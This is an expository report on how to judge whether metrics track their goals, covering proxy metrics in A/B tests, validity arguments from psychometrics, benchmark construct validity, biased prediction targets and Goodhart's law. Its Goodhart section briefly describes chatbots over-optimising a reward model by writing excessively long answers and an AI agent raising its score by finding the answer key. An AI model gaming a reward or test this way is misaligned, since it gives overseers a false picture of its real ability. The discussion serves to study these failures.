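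Tripuraneni and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 1,500 simulated tests. They set the correlation between true effects at 0.2 and the correlation between chance errors at 0.7, and made the variance of the errors twice that of the true effects. A team would expect to see a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/(1 + 2), or 0.53, even though the true effects correlate at only 0.2. The problem also arises in practice. In their own data, the chance errors of many proxies correlated with those of the north star at about 0.6.

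Their correction uses the fact that the spread of measured effects across tests is the sum of the spread of true effects and the spread of chance errors. Differences between users within each test show how large the errors are and how strongly they are correlated. A statistical model can then remove the errors' contribution and estimate the relationship between the true effects.

With that estimate, the researchers combined three proxies that experts had picked into a weighted average. They chose the weights that gave the highest quality for a test of a given size, using the same mathematics that investors use to balance return against risk. Two proxies that carry nearly the same information do not both get a large weight. The researchers judged each proxy on tests that they had not used to calculate its weights.

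| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination by an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the proxy moved by a statistically significant amount. The proxy score is the number of tests in which the proxy and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, converted to a common scale. The new combination had the highest score and quality. Metric 3, which experts had also thought relevant to users' long-term satisfaction, was almost worthless by this measure.

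A quality of 0.302 is still modest. If true effects average about zero and follow a normal distribution, as the researchers assume, the chance that a proxy points in the right direction is 1/2 + arcsin(*q*)/π. For the best combination, that is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The direction is more reliable for the large movements that teams mostly act on, but the figure suggests that a typical small change in even a well-chosen proxy is weak evidence about the north star.

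### Sensitivity against agreement

Metric 2 moved significantly in 37% of the tests but often failed to match the north star, while Metric 1 matched it much better but moved significantly in only 6%. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* finds the same pattern across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The more sensitive a metric was, the less closely its early movements tended to follow the north star's later ones. The early value of the north star itself was the least sensitive metric and the best predictor of the north star's later value.

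The paper defines sensitivity in the same way. It measures agreement as the correlation between an experiment's early effect on the metric and its effect on the north star near the end, typically over the last seven days. An algorithm then tries many weighted averages of the metrics and keeps those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other average does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

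This procedure produced proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction. The team still has to choose among them by deciding how much agreement to give up for a faster answer. The comparison also ends when the experiment does, so a proxy that passes has predicted the north star's value near the end of a test, but not necessarily a year later. The paper also acknowledges that noise in the north star makes it hard to separate real agreement from the shared error that Tripuraneni and colleagues set out to remove.

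Choosing a proxy does not oblige a team to ignore the north star. Where a company can measure both by the end of a test, Chou proposes basing the decision on a blend of the two:

*Z* = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*

*P* and *Y* are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The company launches a change if *Z* is significantly above zero. Chou looks for the weight that gives the largest expected gain in the north star from the changes the company launches. For reasonably large tests, the best pair of weights (*a*, 1 − *a*) is very nearly proportional to:

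(Σ + (1 + *z*²) · 2Ω/*n*)⁻¹ Γ

Σ and Ω are tables of variances and covariances, Σ for the true effects across past tests and Ω for the differences between individual users. *n* is the number of users in each group, and *z* is the threshold for significance. Γ measures how closely the true effect on each metric moves with the true effect on the north star. The exponent −1 means matrix inversion, the equivalent of division, so noisier metrics get less weight. As *n* grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and all the weight shifts to the north star.

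Chou applied the formula to 15 A/B tests at Netflix, which included 50 new versions in total. The proxy was an early action he calls clicks, and the north star was a later one he calls plays. Clicks changed significantly for about 60% of the versions and plays for about 25%. To see whether shared error was inflating the relationship, he split the users in each test in half and compared the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other. The result hardly changed, so shared error had little effect in these data.

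At the median size of about 5 million users per group, the best blend gave 52% of the weight to clicks and 48% to plays. Below about 2 million users, clicks got all of the weight, and at 25 million, plays got about 90%. Chou estimates that, at every size in the data, the blend would have earned more than either metric alone, and clicks alone would have earned more than plays alone. The second result strongly supports using a proxy. These figures come from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, and Chou does not report what happened after Netflix launched changes on this basis.

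His simulations also show that larger tests can make it riskier to rely on a proxy. Among changes that have no effect on the north star, a rule based on the north star alone launches 5%, whatever the size of the test. A rule based on the proxy alone launches more, and the share grows with the number of users because a large test detects even a slight rise in the proxy. With his baseline settings, in which true effects on the two metrics correlate at 0.8, the share is about 28% with 1,000 users per group and about 45% with 20,000. The blend avoids most of this problem because larger tests shift its weight to the north star.

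### Checking an offline evaluation

Past experiments can also test offline evaluations. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. In early rounds of its web track, several teams tried using the links between web pages to improve their results, and concluded that links were at best no help and probably did harm. Links are extremely helpful in web search, but the tasks and the standards of relevance in those rounds did not represent how people use the web. This error was the opposite of the one with the heart-drug surrogate, which made a harmful treatment look good.

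Thomas and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, describe two ways to look for such errors. The first is to damage a system on purpose and see whether the metric falls. For web search, they have switched off features such as spelling correction. Because they control the amount of damage, they can also learn how sensitive the metric is. The second is to collect past experiments whose value to users is already known. For one such collection at Microsoft's search engine Bing, the original experimenters and evaluation specialists reviewed each experiment, using evidence that included user studies and direct feedback, and decided whether the change had been good or bad for searchers. Anyone proposing a new metric could then check it against these judgments.

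Deliberately damaging a system is a limited test of a metric. A metric that falls when experimenters disable spelling correction has passed a fairly easy test, and it may still fail to detect a kind of improvement that nobody has built yet.

### When the next change is different

All of these methods assume that the next change will resemble the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, model each experiment as an independent draw from a single population of experiments. They call this a strong assumption that does not suit every application, but they found no significant evidence against it in their own data, where the changes were broadly similar.

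The hidden button shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the firm had run 50 earlier tests of clearer wording and better search, and that whenever the assistant closed more chats, it also solved more problems. That record would be evidence about wording and search, but poor evidence about hiding the button, which raises the closing rate by making it harder to leave. Even for changes of the same kind, 50 tests without a reversal are compatible with a true reversal rate of about 6%.

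People have to judge which past experiments are relevant, and they can dismiss relevant ones or rely on irrelevant ones. The investigators in the heart trial had reason to continue with moricizine after the other two drugs failed, since a surrogate can work for one drug and not for another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to people with kinds of heart disease it had not studied. The judgement is especially difficult for AI products because they keep acquiring new uses, as the 2026 roundtable paper notes.

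Supporters of the view can reply that this is a reason to keep experimenting. A company can measure the north star directly in some of its tests, especially tests of unfamiliar changes, and update its estimates when the relationship shifts. This is good advice for a company with millions of users, but a hospital that buys one system, or a firm with a few thousand customers, may never run enough experiments to estimate the relationship.

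Past A/B tests also give little support to claims about whether a system achieves its goal, because each test only compares two versions. If the share of problems solved were 0.3 + 0.2*m* instead of the earlier 0.6 + 0.2*m*, where *m* is the share of chats closed, the difference between any two versions would be the same. But a version that closed 60% of chats would solve 42% of problems instead of 72%.

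A last difficulty is that the north star is usually a proxy too. In Chou's results, changes that raised clicks at Netflix also tended to raise plays. Thomas and colleagues report, without giving figures, that optimising for clicks did not get Netflix the subscriber retention it ultimately wanted. Both can be true, because plays and retention are different outcomes. Retention is itself only indirect evidence that subscribers are better off.

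Agreement can weaken quickly along such a chain. If effects on clicks correlate with effects on plays at 0.7, and effects on plays correlate with effects on the goal at 0.7, the correlation between effects on clicks and effects on the goal could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations were 0.9, it would be at least 0.62. More tests of clicks against plays would improve the estimate of the first correlation but not the second.

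## The view that a metric needs an argument for its validity

Researchers can check a proxy against its goal in past experiments only if somebody measured the goal, and many goals can't be measured. Psychologists have long had this problem, because they have no direct measure of intelligence or extroversion to compare a test with. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers use many pieces of indirect evidence to argue for what such a test's scores mean. Some AI researchers now want developers to support their metrics in the same way.

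On this view, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score for a particular use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A high mark in a maths exam may be good evidence that a student is ready for the next course but poor evidence that they would make a good engineer.

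Samuel Messick later widened the view to include the consequences of using a test. Michael Kane turned it into a procedure, in which the person who relies on a score writes out every step from the score to the decision and supports each one. For the invented support assistant, which closes 600 of 1,000 chats, the steps might be:

1. The log counts closed chats correctly.
2. The assistant would close about 60% of other chats of the same kind.
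3. When the assistant closes a chat, it has usually solved the customer's problem.
4. It solves enough problems for the firm to keep it.

An engineer can check the first step against the log, and a larger sample supports the second. The third step requires following up with customers, and the fourth requires weighing costs and alternatives. Good evidence for one step cannot make up for missing evidence at another.

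### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues group the evidence under five kinds of validity, which they take from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing. The firm could use all five to examine the claim that its assistant solves customers' problems.

An evaluation has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases. The closing rate covers only customers who started a chat, so it excludes people with urgent problems if they phone the firm instead.

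Criterion validity is the extent to which scores agree with a trusted standard. The standard can be another measurement taken under the same conditions (concurrent validity) or a later outcome (predictive validity). The firm might use follow-up calls as its standard. In the invented figures, the correlation between a closed chat and a solved problem is only 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a closed chat is weak evidence about whether that particular customer got help.

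Construct validity is about whether the metric captures the intended construct and nothing else. It has three parts:

- Structural validity requires the metric to reflect the parts of the construct. Solving a problem takes a correct answer, a customer who can act on it and a result that lasts, and a count of closed chats does not separate these.
- Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same thing. If the assistant solves more problems, fewer customers should get in touch again about the same problem.
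- Discriminant validity requires the metric to differ from measures of other things, such as how hard it is to reach a person. The closing rate failed here when the firm hid the button for reaching one.

External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. A solution rate measured in chats about deliveries may not hold for chats about refunds, or for a product the firm launches next year.

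Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a metric. Suppose managers assume the 600 closed chats need no work from staff, and keep only enough staff for the other 400. If the 120 customers whose chats were closed without a solution come back, the staff will have 520 cases to handle.

Psychometricians disagree about whether the consequences of using a test belong in the definition of validity. Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On their account, a thermometer is valid even if people use its readings badly. The disagreement matters little in practice to a developer, who must consider the consequences of relying on a deployment metric under either definition.

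### A wider gap needs stronger evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues propose that developers should need stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. They give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Claiming that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra would require much less further evidence than claiming that it reasons about maths as well as a human expert.

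They work through a harder case with GPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that a model can answer such questions, the test measures that ability directly. The developer mainly has to show that the questions cover the three fields well and that the result would hold for similar questions.

A claim about scientific questions in general needs criterion validity as well. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that scores predict later performance on other specialised assessments, and they suggest comparing the scores with results from real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs all five kinds of validity. High scores could come from memorised facts, and nobody had shown that the scores agree with those from other tests of reasoning. GPQA's designers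 did compare the scores with those of people who could search the web, which partly checks whether the questions require more than looking things up. But those people had a time limit, which may have made the test harder for them in ways unrelated to reasoning.

An advantage of this approach is that a metric that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrow one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the paper, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

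Evidence from past experiments also fits this approach. Salaudeen and colleagues, following the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, hold that a score that reliably predicts the needed outcome can be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what construct it measures. A metric's good record in past A/B tests is therefore evidence of criterion validity, at least for changes of the same kind.

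The rule's main weakness is that nobody has a unit for the width of a gap or the strength of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of the GPQA claims subjective. So two reasonable people could accept the rule but disagree about whether a developer has met it.

### How often benchmark designers make the argument

Many language-model benchmarks are named after constructs such as reasoning or safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well benchmark designers connect their tests to these constructs.

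The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened those and kept 522, from which 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how each article defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

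| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all of their tasks from data that was easy to get.

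The 53.4% figure is generous, because the reviewers counted designers who merely suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. A benchmark may still be good even if its designers gave no evidence. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong when designers skip the argument. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a maths contest that bans calculators. The contest's setters chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Other benchmarks require answers in a strict data format. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out that a model that is bad at producing the format can appear incapable of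 many other tasks. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately.

### From a concept to a metric

A team sometimes has to decide what its goal means before it can ask whether a metric fits. The philosophers Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose a procedure for this in *Measuring the right thing*. The team starts from a concept, such as fairness, and chooses a conception, a more specific account of what the concept requires. It then derives a metric from the conception, and it has to justify both steps.

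Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. The bank could compare how often two groups of applicants get loans (demographic parity) or how the groups' false positive rates differ. A false positive is a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In almost all cases, no algorithm can satisfy all the common fairness metrics at once.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups and knows exactly which of them could repay, 800 in the first group and 500 in the second. If it approves 700 people in each group, it achieves demographic parity, but at least 200 people in the second group get loans they cannot repay. If it lends to everyone who can repay and no one else, both groups have a false positive rate of zero, but their approval rates are 80% and 50%. The bank could not determine which result is fairer by collecting more data.

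Buijsman and Veluwenkamp choose a conception by asking what purpose the concept serves in the given setting. In the loan example, they use the philosopher John Rawls's theory that inequalities are acceptable only if they most benefit the worst off. They then look for the metric that best tracks how the worst-off group fares. In simulations they cite, false positives harmed applicants by far the most, because a default leaves people much worse off than if they had never borrowed. The bank should therefore look first at false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, the same conception may favor looking at false negatives, since a missed illness can harm a patient the most.

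The procedure lets readers criticize the choice of conception but cannot make that choice uncontroversial. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that the earlier study behind the loan example relied on Rawls's influence instead of defending the choice of his theory. They also warn that one metric is rarely enough. An employer that hired people by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, but most applicants would think the lottery unfair.

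The support firm must also choose what counts as a solved problem. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund but accepts a small voucher and leaves happy. The assistant succeeded if solving a problem means satisfying the customer, but failed if it means giving customers what the firm owes them. A satisfaction survey would not detect that failure.

### Cost of care as a proxy for need

A 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues describes a well-known example of a failed argument from a metric to a goal. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. The reasoning was that sicker people need more care, which costs more, so patients with high predicted costs should be those in greatest need.

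Obermeyer and his colleagues had the algorithm's scores, diagnoses, test results and costs for 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health. The scores seemed to predict cost about equally well for both groups. But Zhang and Coston (2026) recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

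The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data with different target variables. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the highest scores when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

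The inference from cost to need failed because it required equally ill people to cost about the same, and they did not. Standard accuracy tests could not reveal this because they compared predictions with costs. The same score might have been valid for planning a hospital's budget.

### Targets that developers know to be wrong

Developers sometimes use a target variable that they know does not match their goal. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten published AI tools that use doctors' written notes to support clinical decisions. In three of them, the target did not match the clinical goal.

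One team wanted to match patients who had lower back pain with the best treatment. Its data recorded only which treatment each patient was referred to, not whether it worked, so the model learned to predict referrals. Another team wanted to find cancer patients whose depression doctors were missing. Its training data labelled those patients as not depressed, because no doctor had diagnosed them. A third team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official criteria, but trained its model on past decisions that did not always follow them.

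The developers of all three tools discussed these problems in their papers and explained that better data did not exist or would take too much time and money to create. Data scientists whom Guerdan interviewed made similar compromises. Kernahan and colleagues add an account of how the original goal then disappeared. The developers justified continuing by pointing to other goals that the data could support, such as speeding up a process or showing that a new source of data improved predictions. The short summaries of their tools then left out the limitation. For example, the abstract of the back-pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model could not do.

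Changing a goal during a project is often sensible, because a team may learn that it misunderstood the problem. Kernahan and colleagues found no sign of this in these cases. The patients still had the original problem, but the teams had switched to one that their data could address. Ten papers are too few to estimate how common this is, and the researchers could not rule out hidden faults in the other seven.

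A model's target can also have the right name but measure the wrong quantity. Child-welfare agencies want to know which children would be at risk if nobody intervened. Suppose an agency has records of 100 similar families. It gave services to 50 of them, and 5 of those later came back to its attention. Of the 50 that got no services, 20 came back. A model trained on all the records learns a risk of 25%, but the risk without services is 40%. If *Y* is the recorded outcome, *Y*(0) the outcome without services and *X* what the agency knows about a family, the model learns E(*Y* | *X*), but the agency needs E(*Y*(0) | *X*). Training only on families that got no services would correct the error if they did not differ from the others in ways the records don't show.

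Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with this problem when asked to write a predictive model. Without a hint, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 did so in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses handled the problem correctly.

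People may not catch the error either. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned AI assistants an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts who used them chose the measure their assistant had been assigned.

### Data that companies collect for regulators

The purpose of collecting data also limits the conclusions it can support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records on driverless cars. Companies that test such cars in California have had to report disengagements and the miles their cars travelled. A national safety regulator also requires companies to report certain crashes. California's regulator describes its reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies, although readers may be tempted to rank companies by figures like these.

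Suppose one company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars drove 20 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the second company had the higher crash rate, at 5 per million miles compared with 2. Lin and colleagues call the missing denominator an exposure mismatch. Even the corrected rates may not be comparable. The second company may drive in a crowded city centre while the first drives on quiet suburban roads (a domain mismatch). One company may have better sensors and record minor collisions that the other misses (a capture mismatch). A count of reported crashes is also not the same as the ability to drive safely (a construct mismatch).

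One study made a better comparison, between crashes during 7.14 million miles of driving by Waymo's driverless cars and estimates for human drivers. But severe crashes are so rare that comparing them convincingly can require hundreds of millions of miles. The company that runs the cars usually has the best mileage data and also has an interest in the result.

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that specifies the capability to be compared, the outcome measured, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and what the system is compared with. They have not tested whether such contracts improve conclusions. Their warning would also apply to a bank that had to log complaints about its chat assistant, because a rise in complaints might mean that the assistant got worse, that more customers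 used it, or that the bank made complaining easier.

### How much evidence is enough

No argument for a metric's validity is conclusive, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. He observed that people demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

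A simple calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Let *p* be the probability that a conclusion is true, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and *H* the harm of acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means:

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

The firm should be at least 80% confident if the harm is four times the benefit, and at least 99% confident if the harm is 99 times the benefit. The same follow-up study might therefore justify letting an assistant answer questions about delivery times but not about drug doses.

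Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a claim about the strength of the evidence. Whoever is right about scientists, Jeffrey's solution does not help a firm deciding whether to release a system, because the firm must either release it or not.

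Heather Douglas extended Rudner's point in 2000 to choices that researchers make much earlier, such as how to classify ambiguous observations. When the support firm follows up its closed chats, some customers will say that their problem is partly solved. The firm makes part of its decision when it chooses how to count these answers, because counting them as successes makes it more likely to keep a bad assistant and counting them as failures makes it more likely to drop a good one.

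The people who benefit from a decision may not be the ones harmed if it is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that stakeholders agree in advance on how much risk each will accept. They would require independent replication for a claim about reasoning in medical triage, but much less evidence for a claim about reasoning in puzzle games.

### What would refute a validity argument

Critics can object that a developer could construct an argument for almost any metric. The developer could say that the assistant has improved if the closing rate rises, and that it has taken on harder questions if the rate falls. Cronbach and Meehl's theory seems to make such excuses easier. They held that researchers should validate a measure against a network of expectations about how the construct relates to other things. When one expectation fails, a researcher can blame the measure, what it was compared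 with, or the theory that predicted the relationship. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, the economists Dell and Rambachan (2026) accept that a failed check may reveal a fault in the theory rather than the measure.

Defenders of the approach can answer by stating in advance what result would make them give up the conclusion. Dell and Rambachan require something close to this. They define validation as tying a measure to explicit, observable criteria, and they reject informal assurances that a proxy is reasonable. The support firm could commit to following up 200 closed chats and withdrawing its claim if fewer than 75% of those customers got a solution. The old version of the assistant, with a true rate of 80%, would fail this test by chance about 3% of the time, and the version with the hidden button, at 65%, would pass less than 1% of the time.

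In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) developed a formal test of this kind for cases where nobody can observe the intended outcome but acceptable proxies for it exist. The analyst also names an impermissible outcome, which the algorithm should not predict, such as an applicant's race. The test starts by assuming that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as an acceptable proxy. The algorithm passes only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption, so the burden of proof is on the algorithm's defenders.

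Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict which law students would get above-median grades in their first year. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of students.

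Part of the result for race could come from the make-up of the data, because 93% of the students were White. Coston's procedure converts the model's scores into a separate set of probabilities for each outcome. Even with a useless score, every student would get a 93% chance of being White, which is nearly right for most of them, but only even odds of above-median grades. Another of Coston's figures does not have this problem. The model ranked a randomly chosen White student above a randomly chosen non-White one 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one without only 63% of the time. This is good reason to doubt that the model mainly measures academic promise.

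Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive because the sample may have been too small. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, narrowly failed her test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing is also limited evidence, because it counts against only one rival explanation and the algorithm may still be predicting something else that nobody thought to test.

Benchmarks can fail such checks as well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should agree more closely than those from benchmarks of different constructs. For safety constructs, the rankings often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely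 as benchmarks of the same capability.

One of the clearest failures was BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. This failure matters because, as Desai and colleagues report, the BBQ result is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

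A defender of BBQ could still reply that the other bias benchmarks are faulty, or that "bias" covers several different things. Desai and colleagues allow for the second possibility. But if bias is several things, a good score on BBQ is evidence about at most one of them, and a company can no longer cite it to show that a model is unbiased. Defenders of a metric can answer almost any result by repeatedly narrowing their claim about what it measures, but the narrower claim may be of little use to them.

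Developers can also avoid refutation by repeating a test until they pass. Coston warns against changing the model, its inputs or the choice of proxy until the desired result appears, and corrects for the number of models and outcomes she tests. If a test wrongly passes 5% of the models that should fail, a developer who tries 20 unrelated models of this kind without a correction has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

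## The view that a metric loses its value as evidence once it is optimised

If a developer tries 20 models and reports the one that passes a test, the pass is weaker evidence because the developer also used the test to choose the model. Many economists, social scientists and AI researchers think this problem is general, and that the more people optimise a metric, the less they can learn from it about the goal. If they are right, good results in past experiments and careful arguments for a metric's validity can stop being good evidence once people optimise the metric, because both apply to the metric as it was before.

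### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the best-known version of this claim in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. A central bank may notice that the money supply and spending have risen and fallen together for years, and try to control spending through the money supply. Goodhart warned that such a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

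People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version instead, from a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart claimed only that a relationship between two quantities tends to break when someone relies on it for control. Strathern's version concerns a single measure and allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it means that a thumbs-up rate stops being a good measure the day a team sets a target for it, even if nobody has yet done anything to raise it.

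The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests. Scores can be good indicators of achievement when teachers teach normally, but once high scores become the aim of teaching, they lose their value as evidence and distort the teaching.

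Campbell's law covers damage to the metric and damage to the activity it measures, and either can happen without the other. A manager who falsifies a support assistant's closing rate ruins the metric without making any customer worse off. A school that drops music to make time for maths may harm its pupils' education even though its maths scores still accurately reflect their ability in maths.

### Four mechanisms

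In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. Several can operate at once.

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a chatbot, scores them all and releases the one with the highest score. The winner is probably better than average, but it probably also benefited from errors in the scoring, so its score will tend to overstate how good it is. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that nobody can avoid this effect, because selecting on any inexact metric also selects for its errors.

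In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) involving a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn that length is good. A chatbot trained to score highly on it can then write answers far longer than any in that data, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues report seeing chatbots do this in other experiments.

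The causal mechanism operates when someone raises the metric without changing what used to make it high. Suppose that more informative answers are longer, and that readers like the information. Choosing the longest of several existing answers would still tend to pick an informative one. Instructing the chatbot to write more words would not add information, so length would stop indicating quality. Similarly, when the invented support firm hid the button for reaching a person, more chats closed but the assistant got no better at solving problems.

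The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI company acts like the breeders if it knows which benchmark its customers consult and trains a model on questions resembling the benchmark's. An AI agent also acts like them if it gets its score by finding the answer key.

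### Proxy failure as a general account

In 2023 Yohan John and three co-authors proposed that such cases share a cause, which they called proxy failure. They argued that whenever someone rewards or selects others using an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They applied the idea to economics, neuroscience and ecology as well as to human institutions, and noted that the failure is often only partial.

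Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, accept much of this but argue that optimisation is only part of the problem. People also prune a proxy so that it is simple enough to understand and pursue, which can make it less faithful to the goal. They discuss a test of social ability in which people judge emotions from 36 photographs of eyes. Researchers routinely add up the answers and compare the totals between populations. But studies in several languages have found that the items do not measure a single thing, and in a review of many samples, half of the estimates of how consistently the items agreed fell below the usual standard. A metric like this is poor evidence even when nobody is trying to raise it.

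Another difficulty is that the account predicts that optimisation will make a metric weaker evidence, but not how much weaker. If partial failures count as confirmation, it is hard to name a result that would refute the account. Developers also need a more exact model to tell whether a particular metric is still good enough for a particular decision.

### The simplest case

Let a candidate's score be *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is the error. The candidates could be versions of a chatbot or single answers. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of a candidate that scores *m* is then:

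E(*V* | *M* = *m*) = *m* × Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)) = *m*/2

A candidate that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. The score is about nine times as likely to come from a value of 1.5 and an error of 1.5 as from a value of 3 and no error, or from a value of 0 and an error of 3. The first combination requires two moderately unusual numbers, while each of the others requires one very unusual number. If the errors had three times the variance of the values, the expected value would be a quarter of the score.

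Choosing from a larger pool makes the overstatement bigger, but it still finds better candidates:

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Expected value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, optimisation never makes things worse. The relationship between score and value also holds, since the expected value is half the score however many candidates the team tries. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the noise. The winner's score is therefore good evidence of attainment only after this correction.

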